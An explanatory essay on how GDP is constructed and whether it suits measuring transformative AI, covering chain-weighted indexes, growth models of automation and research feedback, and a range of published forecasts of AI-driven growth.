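# Is GDP an Adequate Measure of the Impact of Transformative AI?

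## What GDP measures and what it is used to judge about AI

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services produced in a country in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. Economists use it to compare the size of economies and track their growth, and they also use it to judge the impact of artificial intelligence. The central result of *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory of full automation, is that machines able to make more machines would raise the growth rate dramatically. Transformative AI usually means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, and many forecasters quantify this as a tenfold rise in the growth rate of world output. Whether GDP is an adequate measure of AI's impact depends on how statisticians construct it and what one wants to learn from it.

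### From spending to real growth

GDP counts only final goods and services, to avoid double counting. Statisticians count a loaf of bread but not the flour in it, since the price of the loaf already covers the flour. They add up household consumption, investment, government spending and exports, and subtract imports. The total, at the prices people actually paid, is nominal GDP. World output is the sum of all countries' GDP. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation formerly named Open Philanthropy, calls it gross world product (GWP).

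Nominal GDP rises when people produce more, but also when the same output costs more. To separate the two, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, estimates the value of each component of GDP in current dollars, then splits the change in that value into a change in price and a change in quantity. It does this with a deflator, which is a price index for that component. If spending on haircuts rises by 5% and the haircut deflator rises by 3%, the quantity of haircuts has risen by about 2%. When a product improves but its price stays the same, statisticians can treat the improvement as a fall in price, which is called quality adjustment.

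That leaves the problem of adding haircuts to loaves, which have no common unit. The standard solution is to weight each good by what people spend on it. As Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, explains, one can find real GDP growth by multiplying the growth rate of each good's quantity by that good's share of spending, then adding up the results:

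g = Σ sᵢ gᵢ

Here g is real GDP growth, sᵢ is good i's share of total spending, and gᵢ is the growth rate of its quantity. The shares sum to one. For example, an economy might make only bread and computing.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 800 loaves at $1.00 | 816 loaves at $1.20 |
| Computing | 200 hours at $1.00 | 300 hours at $0.60 |
| Nominal GDP | $1,000.00 | $1,159.20 |

Bread makes up 80% of spending in year 1, and its quantity grows by 2%. Computing makes up the other 20% and grows by 50%. Weighting each growth rate by its share of spending gives total growth of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%. This calculation uses year 1 prices, when an hour of computing cost as much as a loaf. At year 2 prices, when it costs half as much as a loaf, growth is only 7.3%. Neither year's prices are the better choice. The usual remedy is the Fisher index, which *Chained Dollar Real GDP*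 (2024) explains for students. It takes the geometric average of the two results, √(1.116 × 1.073) ≈ 1.094, or growth of about 9.4%. Nominal GDP rose by 15.9%, so the deflator for the whole economy rose by about 5.9%.

Statisticians then repeat the calculation for years 2 and 3, years 3 and 4, and so on, and multiply the results together, a method called chain-weighting. The United States adopted this method for its headline figures in 1996, having previously valued every year's output at the prices of one base year.

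The difference can be enormous when the price of one good falls very fast. Suppose the changes in the table repeat every year for ten years. Computing would then make up 92% of output at year-1 prices but only about 1% of spending, because an hour of it would cost less than a cent. Chain-weighted real growth would have fallen from 9.4% a year to about 2.4%, even though the bakers and the computer makers had both kept up their first-year pace. This slowdown follows from weighting by spending, and it is a large part of why the relation between GDP and technology is less simple than it looks.

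Arguments about AI also often involve total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, hours worked by 1% and the stock of machines and buildings by 3%, while workers receive two thirds of national income and the owners of capital one third. The extra inputs then account for ⅔ × 1% + ⅓ × 3%, or about 1.7 percentage points of growth, and the remaining 1.3 points are TFP. Economists often read that remainder as technical progress, but because it is calculated by subtraction, it also includes any errors in measuring output or inputs.

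National accounts took shape in the 1930s and 1940s, when governments wanted to know how far production had fallen in the Depression and how much output a war effort could use. The accounts mostly covered crops, energy and manufactured goods. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that defends GDP against its critics, concedes that the method has trouble with free and continually updated digital services. It also notes that GDP has long left out leisure and unpaid housework and does not measure inequality.

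Economists still use GDP for decent reasons. Much of what people need has a price, and countries compile the figures by common rules, so they can be compared across borders and decades. Real GDP per person also correlates with life expectancy, infant survival, schooling and reported life satisfaction. The Cato Institute acknowledges that some of this correlation is arithmetic, because certain rival indexes of well-being share components with GDP, but most of it is not. The correlation holds among past and present countries, nearly all of which grew at single-digit rates and paid most people through wages. An economy with fully automated production would be well outside that range, so the correlation may not hold there.

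### How a growth rate came to define transformative AI

The original definition of "transformative AI" did not refer to GDP. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to explain which kind of AI Open Philanthropy cared about. He roughly defined it as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He wanted a term for impact that left aside other disputes, such as whether a machine could be conscious or would match people at everything.

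Since this left a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed version with three ways to qualify. AI would qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then transformed the world. It would also qualify if it could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. The third way is for a technology built on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, to drive the transition. The second condition uses economic quantities, but none of the three specifies a growth rate, and surveillance could transform the world without making it richer.

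Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition had something much smaller in mind, closer to the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the charts, including those during the Black Death and the world wars. He added that AI might make such a change more or less inevitable well before it happened, much as the effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, before most of them had occurred.

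Charts show the size of a change but don't provide a test for whether another change is comparable. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares the definitions then in use, objects that it was far from obvious what would count as change comparable to the industrial revolution.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, estimated when the computation needed to train a transformative model might become affordable, which required a more precise definition of transformative AI. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, reports that she defined it as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, provided people use it wherever that would be profitable. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that the economy now doubles about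 every 25 years and would double every two and a half with transformative AI. That would raise annual growth from about 2.8% to about 32%.

A tenfold rise in the growth rate has a historical precedent. World output grew by roughly 0.3% a year before the industrial revolution and by about 3% in modern times, according to the long-run estimates in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021). Estimates of output centuries ago are shaky, however, so the earlier rise may not have been tenfold.

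Cotra's definition concerns what the software would do if firms and governments put it to every profitable use. Davidson's shorthand for it, AI that drives world output to grow at roughly 20–30% a year, omits this proviso and so concerns growth that statisticians could one day record. (He calls growth above 30% "explosive", the outcome that several growth models yield when machines can replace labour.) If regulators forbade most profitable uses, or companies took twenty years to reorganise around them, measured growth might stay at 3%, but the software would still be transformative by Cotra's definition. To tell whether it was, one would need a model of the economy that estimates what growth would have been, because the national accounts record only actual growth.

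Cotra used growth to define transformative AI, but the growth figure played little part in her forecast. She used the date when the training computation becomes affordable as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, and she estimated that computation from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Epoch AI, a research organisation that published a guide to the report, suspected that she would have used the same comparisons under a somewhat different definition. She conceded to Filan that a definition based on impact is not very concrete about what the software would look like, but she thought it identified what was worth anticipating. Kokotajlo objects to the definition but describes it as the standard one.

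### Five questions that GDP is asked to answer

Using a GDP growth rate to mark the arrival of transformative AI makes it easy to judge everything else about AI's impact by that rate too, which mixes together at least five different questions. GDP may be an adequate measure for one question but a poor one for another, so a good objection to using it for one does not automatically apply to the rest.

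The oldest use of real GDP is to judge how much better off people are. Official statisticians have long read it this way. In 1992, the Bureau of Economic Analysis explained that a quantity index of consumption measures whether the standard of living is rising or falling. The formula above best supports this reading when rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same proportions. Economists call this homothetic preferences, and Trammell assumes it when he first sets out the formula. A separate concern is that output per person doesn't show how income is distributed. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* describes how wages may rise or fall while output explodes, because workers receive a shrinking share of a growing total. Output per person could then rise sharply while people who live by their wages got poorer.

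Measured growth can differ from the pace of technological progress, although the use of total factor productivity (TFP) makes the two easy to confuse. In the bread and computing economy, computer makers improved at the same rapid rate for ten years while measured growth fell by three quarters. The falling figure shows something about what a household could buy, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what engineers had become able to do.

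People also use growth to predict when a particular technology, sometimes AI itself, will arrive. David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to ten thousand years of world output, and in its median projection output reaches infinity in 2047. From this, Kokotajlo calculates a median date of 2037 for transformative AI, though he doesn't endorse the method and doubts that Roodman would. He argues that growth is an effect of what AI can do, so this is like extrapolating global temperatures to predict fossil fuel consumption. For more distant technologies, such as space settlement, mind uploading (running a copy of a person's mind on a computer) or advanced nanotechnology, the reasoning is that if growth speeds up tenfold, they must arrive in a tenth of the time. That inference requires a link between total output and the specific obstacles each technology faces, and the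 growth rate doesn't establish one.

People also use GDP growth as a warning sign. Many hope that the economy will visibly speed up before AI becomes dangerous, which would leave time to react. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines a slow "takeoff" as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Kokotajlo has also heard the converse argument, that transformative AI can't be less than five years away because it would already be showing up in output. He thinks people should watch for the point of no return, after which they have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Whether that comes before or after growth picks up is an open question, and it can't be answered from how GDP is constructed.

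The fifth question, how large a part of the economy AI is, seems like the one national accounts should answer best, and they do for spending but not for quantity. According to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), a blog post on recent estimates for the United States, computing capacity for AI has been growing by more than 200% a year, faster than spending on it, while the computation needed for a fixed level of performance has been falling by about two thirds a year. The post puts the combined growth of quality-adjusted AI output at more than 2,000% a year. Tripling both capacity and efficiency would increase output only ninefold, so the larger figure requires either much faster growth or some further adjustment. Even a ninefold increase is far more than spending alone would suggest. Dividing AI's real output by real GDP does not give its share of the economy, because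 chain-weighted components do not add up to the total outside the reference year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Chained-dollar estimates* advises against using them to compute shares for this reason. A share has to be calculated from current-dollar spending, which measures how much buyers pay for AI but not how much they get for the money.

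## How growth models turn AI into a GDP growth rate

National accountants add up thousands of goods. The models that forecast AI's effect on GDP leave nearly all of that detail out and start from a production function, an equation for how much an economy can make with the inputs it has. The textbook version is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour and A is total factor productivity. The exponent α is capital's share of income, which was one third in the earlier TFP example. In growth rates, the equation becomes

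g(Y) = g(A) + α g(K) + (1 − α) g(L)

In growth accounting, economists solve this equation for g(A), as in the TFP example. To forecast growth, they instead guess each term on the right and add them up.

With α at one third, doubling the stock of machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26%. Davidson gives the example of laptops. The first ones make people more productive, but eventually nobody is left to use the extra ones. Twice as many machines also wear out each year, so a country that saves a fixed share of its income eventually spends all its savings on replacements. After that, output per person grows only if A does, and most inventions raise A only once. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Davidson agrees with sceptics that a new technology typically brings a one-time gain, after which growth returns to its usual rate. He expected GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model,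 to follow this pattern. Growth can become much faster and stay that way only if AI changes the form of the equation.

### When machines replace labour

If robots can do every job, labour is no longer a separate input, and doubling the number of robots doubles output. Output is then Y = AK, where K is the number of robots and A is the output per robot. If people save a share s of output and use it to build robots, the stock of robots grows by sAK a year, so the stock and output both grow at the rate sA.

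For example, if 1,000 robots each make goods worth one and a half robots a year (A = 1.5), output is worth 1,500 robots. People consume 80% of it and turn the other 20% into 300 new robots (s = 0.2). The next year, 1,300 robots make output worth 1,950, which is 30% more. Output keeps growing by 30% a year without any new inventions, as long as A and s stay the same. If a tenth of the robots wear out every year, growth falls to 20%. If each robot also makes goods worth only half a robot a year, saving only replaces the worn-out robots and growth is zero. The growth rate therefore depends on how quickly a robot's output covers its cost, which is different from how intelligent the robot is.

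Present-day capital takes years to produce output worth its cost. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) starts its simulations with a capital stock worth three years of output, an investment rate of 20% and 5% depreciation. In the robot equation, these figures give growth of 1.7% a year. To reach 30%, full automation would need machines that are much cheaper relative to what they produce.

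*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments, calculates how cheap AI workers would have to be for growth to exceed 30% a year. Its model holds TFP constant and lets investment increase both ordinary capital and the number of AI workers. In this model, an AI system that does the work of an average American must cost less than about $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output invested. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the actual cost at $15,000 per worker. They divide a guess at the number of operations a human brain performs in a year, about 3 × 10²², by the number that a dollar spent on hardware then bought per year, about 2 × 10¹⁸.

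At a saving rate of 20%, the threshold is also about $15,000, so their estimate barely meets it. A worker costing twice as much would reduce growth to about 18%, and one costing ten times as much to about 6%. The figure also assumes that AI software uses computation as efficiently as the brain does. On the other hand, the calculation holds hardware prices constant, and Davidson estimates that AI chips become twice as efficient every two or three years.

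### The feedback through research

The robot economy grows fast, but at a constant rate. Growth can accelerate if some output funds research that raises A. In his post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman gives the example of an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and makes one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four. Doubling the ordinary inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. There is now four times as much to reinvest, which takes each input from 2 units to 6 and output to 36. Another round would take each input to 42 and output to 1,764, so output would have grown by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49.

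This example assumes that technology never gets harder to improve. In practice it does: Bloom and colleagues, a group of economists who measured the productivity of research, found that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep GDP per person growing at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu take account of this with two equations:

Y = A × K^β

g(A) ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

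Here I is research spending, λ is how strongly it affects productivity growth, and φ is how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. The exponent β is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%.

To see when growth accelerates, suppose first that it is steady. For g(A) to stay constant, research spending has to rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, which means that A grows λ/φ times as fast as research spending. If research spending and capital both grow in line with output, then

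g(Y) = g(A) + β g(K) = (λ/φ + β) × g(Y)

Steady growth is possible only if λ/φ + β equals exactly one. If the sum is less than one, growth from this source fades. If it is more than one, growth keeps speeding up, and output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date.

Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates by Bloom and colleagues to put λ/φ at about 0.32 for the United States. Growth accelerates if λ/φ + β is above 1, so β must be above 0.68. While people do most of the work, β is roughly capital's share of income, or one third, and the sum is only about 0.65. If machines can do everything, doubling the machines should roughly double output, so β is close to 1 and the sum is about 1.32. Growth will therefore accelerate even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the measured rate, provided machines replace people in both production and research.

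Davidson uses the same mechanism to explain economic history. Until about 1880, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then richer families began to have fewer children, and growth at the economic frontier has been roughly constant since. AI workers would restore the loop, because an economy can use its output to make more of them. He estimates that research effort is now about a thousand times what it was two thousand years ago, and guesses that very advanced AI would multiply it by more than a hundred.

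The historical evidence is mixed. Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions long isolated from each other and found that their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE, as the feedback would predict. But when Roodman repeatedly fitted his own model to the data up to some date and checked its prediction for the next one, it didn't do very well around the industrial revolution. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was each time higher than at least 90% of the simulated paths, and since 1990 it has grown more slowly than the model predicts. This looks more like a single large break in the 19th century than a smooth acceleration.

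Roodman's model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, but that range assumes the model is correct. The model also gives odds of 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never explodes, which Roodman treats as a puzzle about the model rather than a forecast. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, output collapsed instead of exploding. He concludes that the world economy is probably less stable, both upward and downward, than standard models imply.

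### Tasks that hold back the rest

All of this assumes that machines can do every task. To examine what happens if they can't, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as the latest stage of a long process in which machines take over tasks one by one. They assumed that tasks complement each other, so a lot of one can't make up for a lack of another. For example, a restaurant with unlimited food but only one waiter can serve only as many people as that waiter can.

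Economists represent this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = Σ wᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)

Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, wᵢ is its weight, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. At σ = ½, a common choice, the formula becomes 1/Y = Σ wᵢ/Yᵢ.

Suppose an economy consists of ten equally important tasks. Machines take over nine of them and get ten times better at them every decade, or about 26% better every year. People do the tenth task and never get better at it.

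| Year | Amount of each automated task | Total output | Growth per year over the past decade | Share of spending on the tenth task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | – | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 18% | 53% |
| 20 | 100 | 9.2 | 6% | 92% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% | 99% |

The machines improve as fast in the third decade as in the first, but output can never exceed 10. As the automated tasks get cheaper, almost all spending moves to the one task that has not improved, and overall growth falls towards that task's growth rate, which here is zero. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol. The same thing happened in the bread and computing economy, though it came from how people spent their money rather than from how firms produce.

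The table leaves out the possibility that workers displaced by machines move to the tenth task. If they all did, and were good at it, ten times as much of that task would get done and the limit on output would rise from 10 to 100. Growth would still slow as output approached the new limit.

Jones and Tonetti derive a simple formula for the extreme case. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share c of total cost, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

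(1 / (1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so with σ at ½, producing infinite amounts of it would raise GDP by about 2%. All the cognitive work that people could do remotely at a computer is estimated at a third of GDP, and an infinite amount of it would raise GDP by 50%. These results depend heavily on σ. The gain from cognitive work is only 14% if σ is ¼, but output more than triples if σ is ¾. If machines do 95% of all tasks, output rises twentyfold at σ = ½ and then grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining 5%. An economy growing at 30% a year would take more than eleven years to grow twentyfold, so bottlenecks of this kind can end explosive growth without preventing it from starting.

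In the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, automating more tasks raises the share of income that goes to capital, while the falling cost of tasks already automated lowers it. These two forces can balance, so growth and capital's share can remain constant even when automation is nearly complete. This fits the 20th century better than the robot economy does. Automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and a lasting increase requires continually automating new tasks. If AI fully automates both production and research, growth can still explode.

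### What the models forecast

The lowest well-known forecast is by Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a small productivity gain in one part of the economy raises total factor productivity (TFP) by the size of the gain multiplied by that part's share of GDP. He therefore needs to estimate the share of tasks that AI will affect and the average cost saving on those tasks. MIT Sloan reports that he expects firms to find AI profitable for only about 5% of tasks within ten years. The working-paper version puts the rise in TFP at no more than 0.66% over the decade, which implies a saving of about 13% on the affected tasks. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives the total gain in GDP as 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, including the effect of increased investment by firms.

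The numbers that go into Acemoglu's calculation are easier to dispute than the method of multiplying share by saving. Aghion and Simon Bunel used different numbers and estimated that AI would raise TFP growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he omits AI's effect on research, which it considers the most important channel. Acemoglu's estimate is best read as a forecast of what AI will save on existing tasks in one decade.

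Jones and Tonetti include research and still find a small effect on growth over the next few decades. They estimate that the US would have had no TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. They then project this process forward, with ideas improving machines and machines helping to produce ideas. Growth speeds up for at least 75 years and eventually passes 5% a year. But output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. The 2040 figure amounts to about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year.

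They ran the model with every task automated by some finite date, with 3% of tasks never automated, and with a case in between. The three paths are almost identical for 75 years, so if automation continues at its historical pace, whether the last tasks are ever automated makes little difference to anyone alive today. The calibration is shaky because they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT what fraction of tasks machines did at different dates, and they warn that the numbers will change.

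By contrast, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) presents a model in which growth during automation would be 2 to 20 times the recent 3% a year. In the model, investment funds computing power and better algorithms, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do just 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of them.

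Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's default timing. It predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely, and puts the optimal investment in AI at $25 trillion for 2025 alone. They added three factors that slow growth: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers who never find other tasks. With these included, growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks.

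The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists the model's omissions, some of which raise its predicted growth while others lower it. The model leaves out technical progress outside AI, which would make growth faster. Instead of competing firms, it has a single planner who invests for everyone's benefit. It also doesn't distinguish physical from mental tasks, so AI software can replace a plumber without anyone building a robot. This last omission seems especially important because physical work may be what limits output once AI can do office work.

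In 2021 Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%, and at more than one in three if AI could do everything a human worker can. Two years later Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and shortages of land and energy, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They all treat these estimates as rough judgments. Davidson also thought explosive growth was unlikely before about 2040, because the data available at the time showed no large part of the economy growing at anything like 30% a year.

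Most economists expect far less growth, even when they assume very capable AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey, asked them to imagine that by 2030 AI could run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive and robots could work in any home or autonomous factory. They gave this scenario a 14% chance. In it, the median economist forecast US growth of 3.3% a year in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050. AI experts forecast 3.7% and 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Without assuming rapid progress, the median respondent in each of the five groups surveyed, from academic economists to the general public, expected 2.5%. The survey's working paper compares this with official and private long-run forecasts, which are typically 1.7%.

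The economists' answers resemble ordinary growth accounting. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that in the rapid scenario they expected TFP growth to rise from 1% to 2.5% a year by 2050, and the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 55%. Faster TFP growth adds 1.5 points to GDP growth, while the fall in participation shrinks the workforce by about half a percent a year, which subtracts around a third of a point. Together these changes would raise growth from the current 2.4% to about 3.5%, which matches the economists' forecast. The match may be partly luck, since these are medians of answers to separate questions. Still, it is what one would expect if the economists think of AI as faster technical progress in an economy that continues to run on human labour.

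### Where the gap comes from

| Source | What AI takes over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 5% of tasks in ten years | TFP up by at most 0.66% in ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti | More tasks each year, at a pace based on 1950–2023 | Output 4% above trend in 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, economists | Most tasks within AI's ability by 2030 | Growth of 3.5% a year in 2050 |
| Potlogea and Ho | Every task eventually, as computing power grows | Growth above 20% a year at 30% of tasks |
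| Erdil and Besiroglu | Every task | Growth of 30% a year or more |

Epoch AI's optimistic model also includes bottlenecks. Its default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, against 0.5 for Jones and Tonetti. In the formula for infinite automation, that difference raises the gain from automating a third of the economy from 50% to about 87%, which is far too little to explain the gap between 0.2 points of extra growth and 20%.

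The speed of automation makes a much larger difference. A gain of 50% adds about 1% a year to growth if spread over forty years, about 4% over ten years, and about 22% over two years. Jones and Tonetti base their speed on a seventy-year period when people had to design a new machine for each new task. In Epoch AI's model, the speed depends on how fast investors can add computing power, since a larger model can do more kinds of task without anyone designing a machine for each. Acemoglu's formula also gives larger results if AI spreads faster. If AI affected half of all tasks within ten years and halved their cost, the gain would be 25%, or more than 2% a year. This figure is rough because Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes.

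Rapid adoption alone can produce a burst of growth. For growth to stay at 30%, machines also have to take over essentially every task, including building more machines, because any task left to people would eventually limit output. The highest forecasts therefore assume that AI can replace labour in all tasks and that firms will let it do so quickly. The economists in the survey were told to assume much of this capability and still forecast 3.5% growth, which suggests that they mostly disagree that firms will adopt AI so quickly, or that they expect some essential work to remain with people. Regulation could keep such work with people, as could customers who want a human carer or teacher.

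In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond argues that the high forecasts follow almost trivially from how the models are set up. He points out that the robot equation depends on output rising exactly in proportion to capital. If the exponent on K is even slightly below one, diminishing returns set in and growth eventually stops. He is right about the long run, but diminishing returns matter less over a decade or two. With an exponent of 0.95, a robot stock that starts out growing at 30% a year is still growing at about 27% when it is ten times as large. With the research feedback, the exponent also doesn't have to be exactly one, since growth accelerates for any β above 0.68.

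Hammond replies that this threshold depends on the return to research staying at 0.32, a number estimated from human researchers in the recent past. He expects the return to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough, as billions of AI researchers work through the easier discoveries. Nobody has data on research efforts of that size, so the estimate could be badly wrong in either direction. A forecast of explosive growth shouldn't depend heavily on a parameter used so far outside the range in which economists measured it.

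He also objects that increasing returns in one industry need not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria might get more efficient the more pizza it makes, but at some point people have had enough pizza and want hamburgers, and better ways to make pizza may not help with those. And he doubts that people would want to buy so much more. If robot owners spent all their income on more robots, he expects that production would outrun demand and profits would collapse, as happened with the empty apartment blocks in China's ghost cities. The models avoid this problem only because their consumers are always willing to buy more. In the robot economy, people consume 80% of output every year, so their consumption also has to grow by 30% a year.

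In every one of these models, output is a single good, Y, which people can either consume or turn into machines, and they can't get tired of it because there is no other good. The many tasks in the CES function are all steps in making that good. Jones and Tonetti considered adding new varieties of goods but decided against it because this would have complicated the model a great deal while leaving many of its predictions the same. Epoch AI's model leaves out how people's purchases change as they get richer. Erdil and Besiroglu define output as what statistical agencies would measure, including new products, but their equations don't represent individual products.

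In a model with only one good, the spending weights used to calculate real GDP growth don't matter. A forecast that Y will grow by 30% a year is therefore consistent with an economy that makes more of the same cars and houses, one that makes mostly data centres, or one whose main products don't exist yet. Trammell argues that in the third case measured growth could stay low while production soared, but a model with one good can't represent the difference.

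## What a tenfold acceleration would compress

A model with a single good can forecast how fast output will grow, but not what the growth will consist of. For that, forecasters often turn to history, reasoning that if the economy grows ten times as fast, a hundred years of change will happen in ten. This is nearly right for total output, but applying it to inventions, wars and institutions requires assumptions beyond the growth rate.

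An economy that grows at a rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years at 3% and 2.6 years at 30%. Ten years at 30% multiply output by 1.3¹⁰, or about 14, while a century at 3% multiplies it by 1.03¹⁰⁰, or about 19. The decade falls short because 3% annual growth compounds to 34% over ten years, so an economy would have to grow by 34% a year, not 30%, to fit a decade's growth into each year. Ten years at 30% are equivalent to about 89 years at 3%.

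Population growth matters more to this comparison than the missing eleven years. World population roughly quadrupled over the past century, so if output grew 19-fold, output per person grew less than fivefold. AI would presumably not speed up births. In a decade of 30% annual growth, population might rise by a tenth, and output per person would then rise more than twelvefold. The average person would see a much bigger change than over the past century, even though total output would grow less.

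Growth of 30% a year for 25 years would multiply output about 700-fold, an increase that would take more than 220 years at 3%.

### Three meanings of "ten times faster"

"Ten times faster" can mean that output grows at ten times the rate, that people and machines do ten times as much research, or that every process in society takes a tenth of the time. These meanings are easy to confuse, but a decade would look very different under each.

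In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson writes that if output grew 30% a year, ten years' worth of improvements to housing, medical care, computers and software would happen in one. Electrification took from about 1880 to 1950 in Britain and the United States, and he calculates that at that pace it would have taken seven years. Going from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983 to 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021 would have taken four. He adds that some sectors could speed up more than others, and that fundamental physics might not speed up at all, as long as total output does.

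That caveat is right, but it weakens his examples. If only the total has to grow ten times as fast, electrification may not speed up. The robot economy in the previous section grew by 30% a year without any inventions. After ten years its people would have fourteen times as much of the same goods and services.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, start from research instead, and they don't think ten times the research effort would produce a century of progress in a decade. They use the same kind of research equation as Erdil and Besiroglu, with λ (the effect of research effort) at 0.75 and φ (how quickly ideas get harder to find) at 2.4. Because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, ten times the effort makes technology improve only 10^0.75, or about 5.6, times as fast at first. Ideas then get harder to find, so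 if effort stayed at ten times its normal path for a decade, the equation implies that the speed-up would shrink to about 2.6-fold and the decade would yield some 36 years of normal progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to rise by a factor of 600 or more over the ten years to yield a full century of progress.

They think AI could supply far more than that. In their conservative scenario, AI's research effort first matches that of all human researchers and then grows fivefold every year, or ten-million-fold in a decade. According to the equation, this produces more than three hundred years of progress.

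They define a century of technology as a hundred years in which TFP grows by 1.25% a year, which raises it about 3.5-fold. Fitting that increase into a decade would require TFP growth of about 13% a year. This is an extraordinary rate, but it isn't the same as 30% growth in output, which also depends on the number of machines and workers. When they discuss how fast industry could expand, they explicitly set GDP aside and talk about physical production, partly because of the Baumol effect and partly because new products make GDP ambiguous.

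The events of a century would fit into a decade only if every process ran at ten times its usual speed. A tenfold increase in the growth rate or in research effort would not be enough.

### The past century at ten times the speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a tenfold acceleration starting in 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens late that year. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb explodes in early 1927. By mid-1929 people have walked on the moon, and the number of transistors on a chip then rises a millionfold in four years. Penicillin, the contraceptive pill, the structure of DNA, the internet and genetically modified crops are all discovered or invented before 1935.

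Political leaders also have to act faster. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a single year. The United Nations, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear in less than eight months. There is more than one nuclear close call a year on average, and Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum over Cuba.

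| Process | Actual time | At ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Electrification of Britain and the United States | 70 years | 7 years |
| Second World War | 6 years | 7 months |
| From the discovery of fission to the first atomic test | 6.5 years | 8 months |
| Cuban Missile Crisis | 13 days | 31 hours |
| A US presidential term | 4 years | 5 months |
| A pregnancy | 9 months | 4 weeks |

The last two rows show what is wrong with uniform compression. A decade would still contain two or three presidential terms rather than the twenty-five in a century, and AI won't shorten pregnancies. If everything did speed up equally, including how fast people think and grow up, the same events would happen sooner, and people would notice little except that the seasons seemed to last ten times as long.

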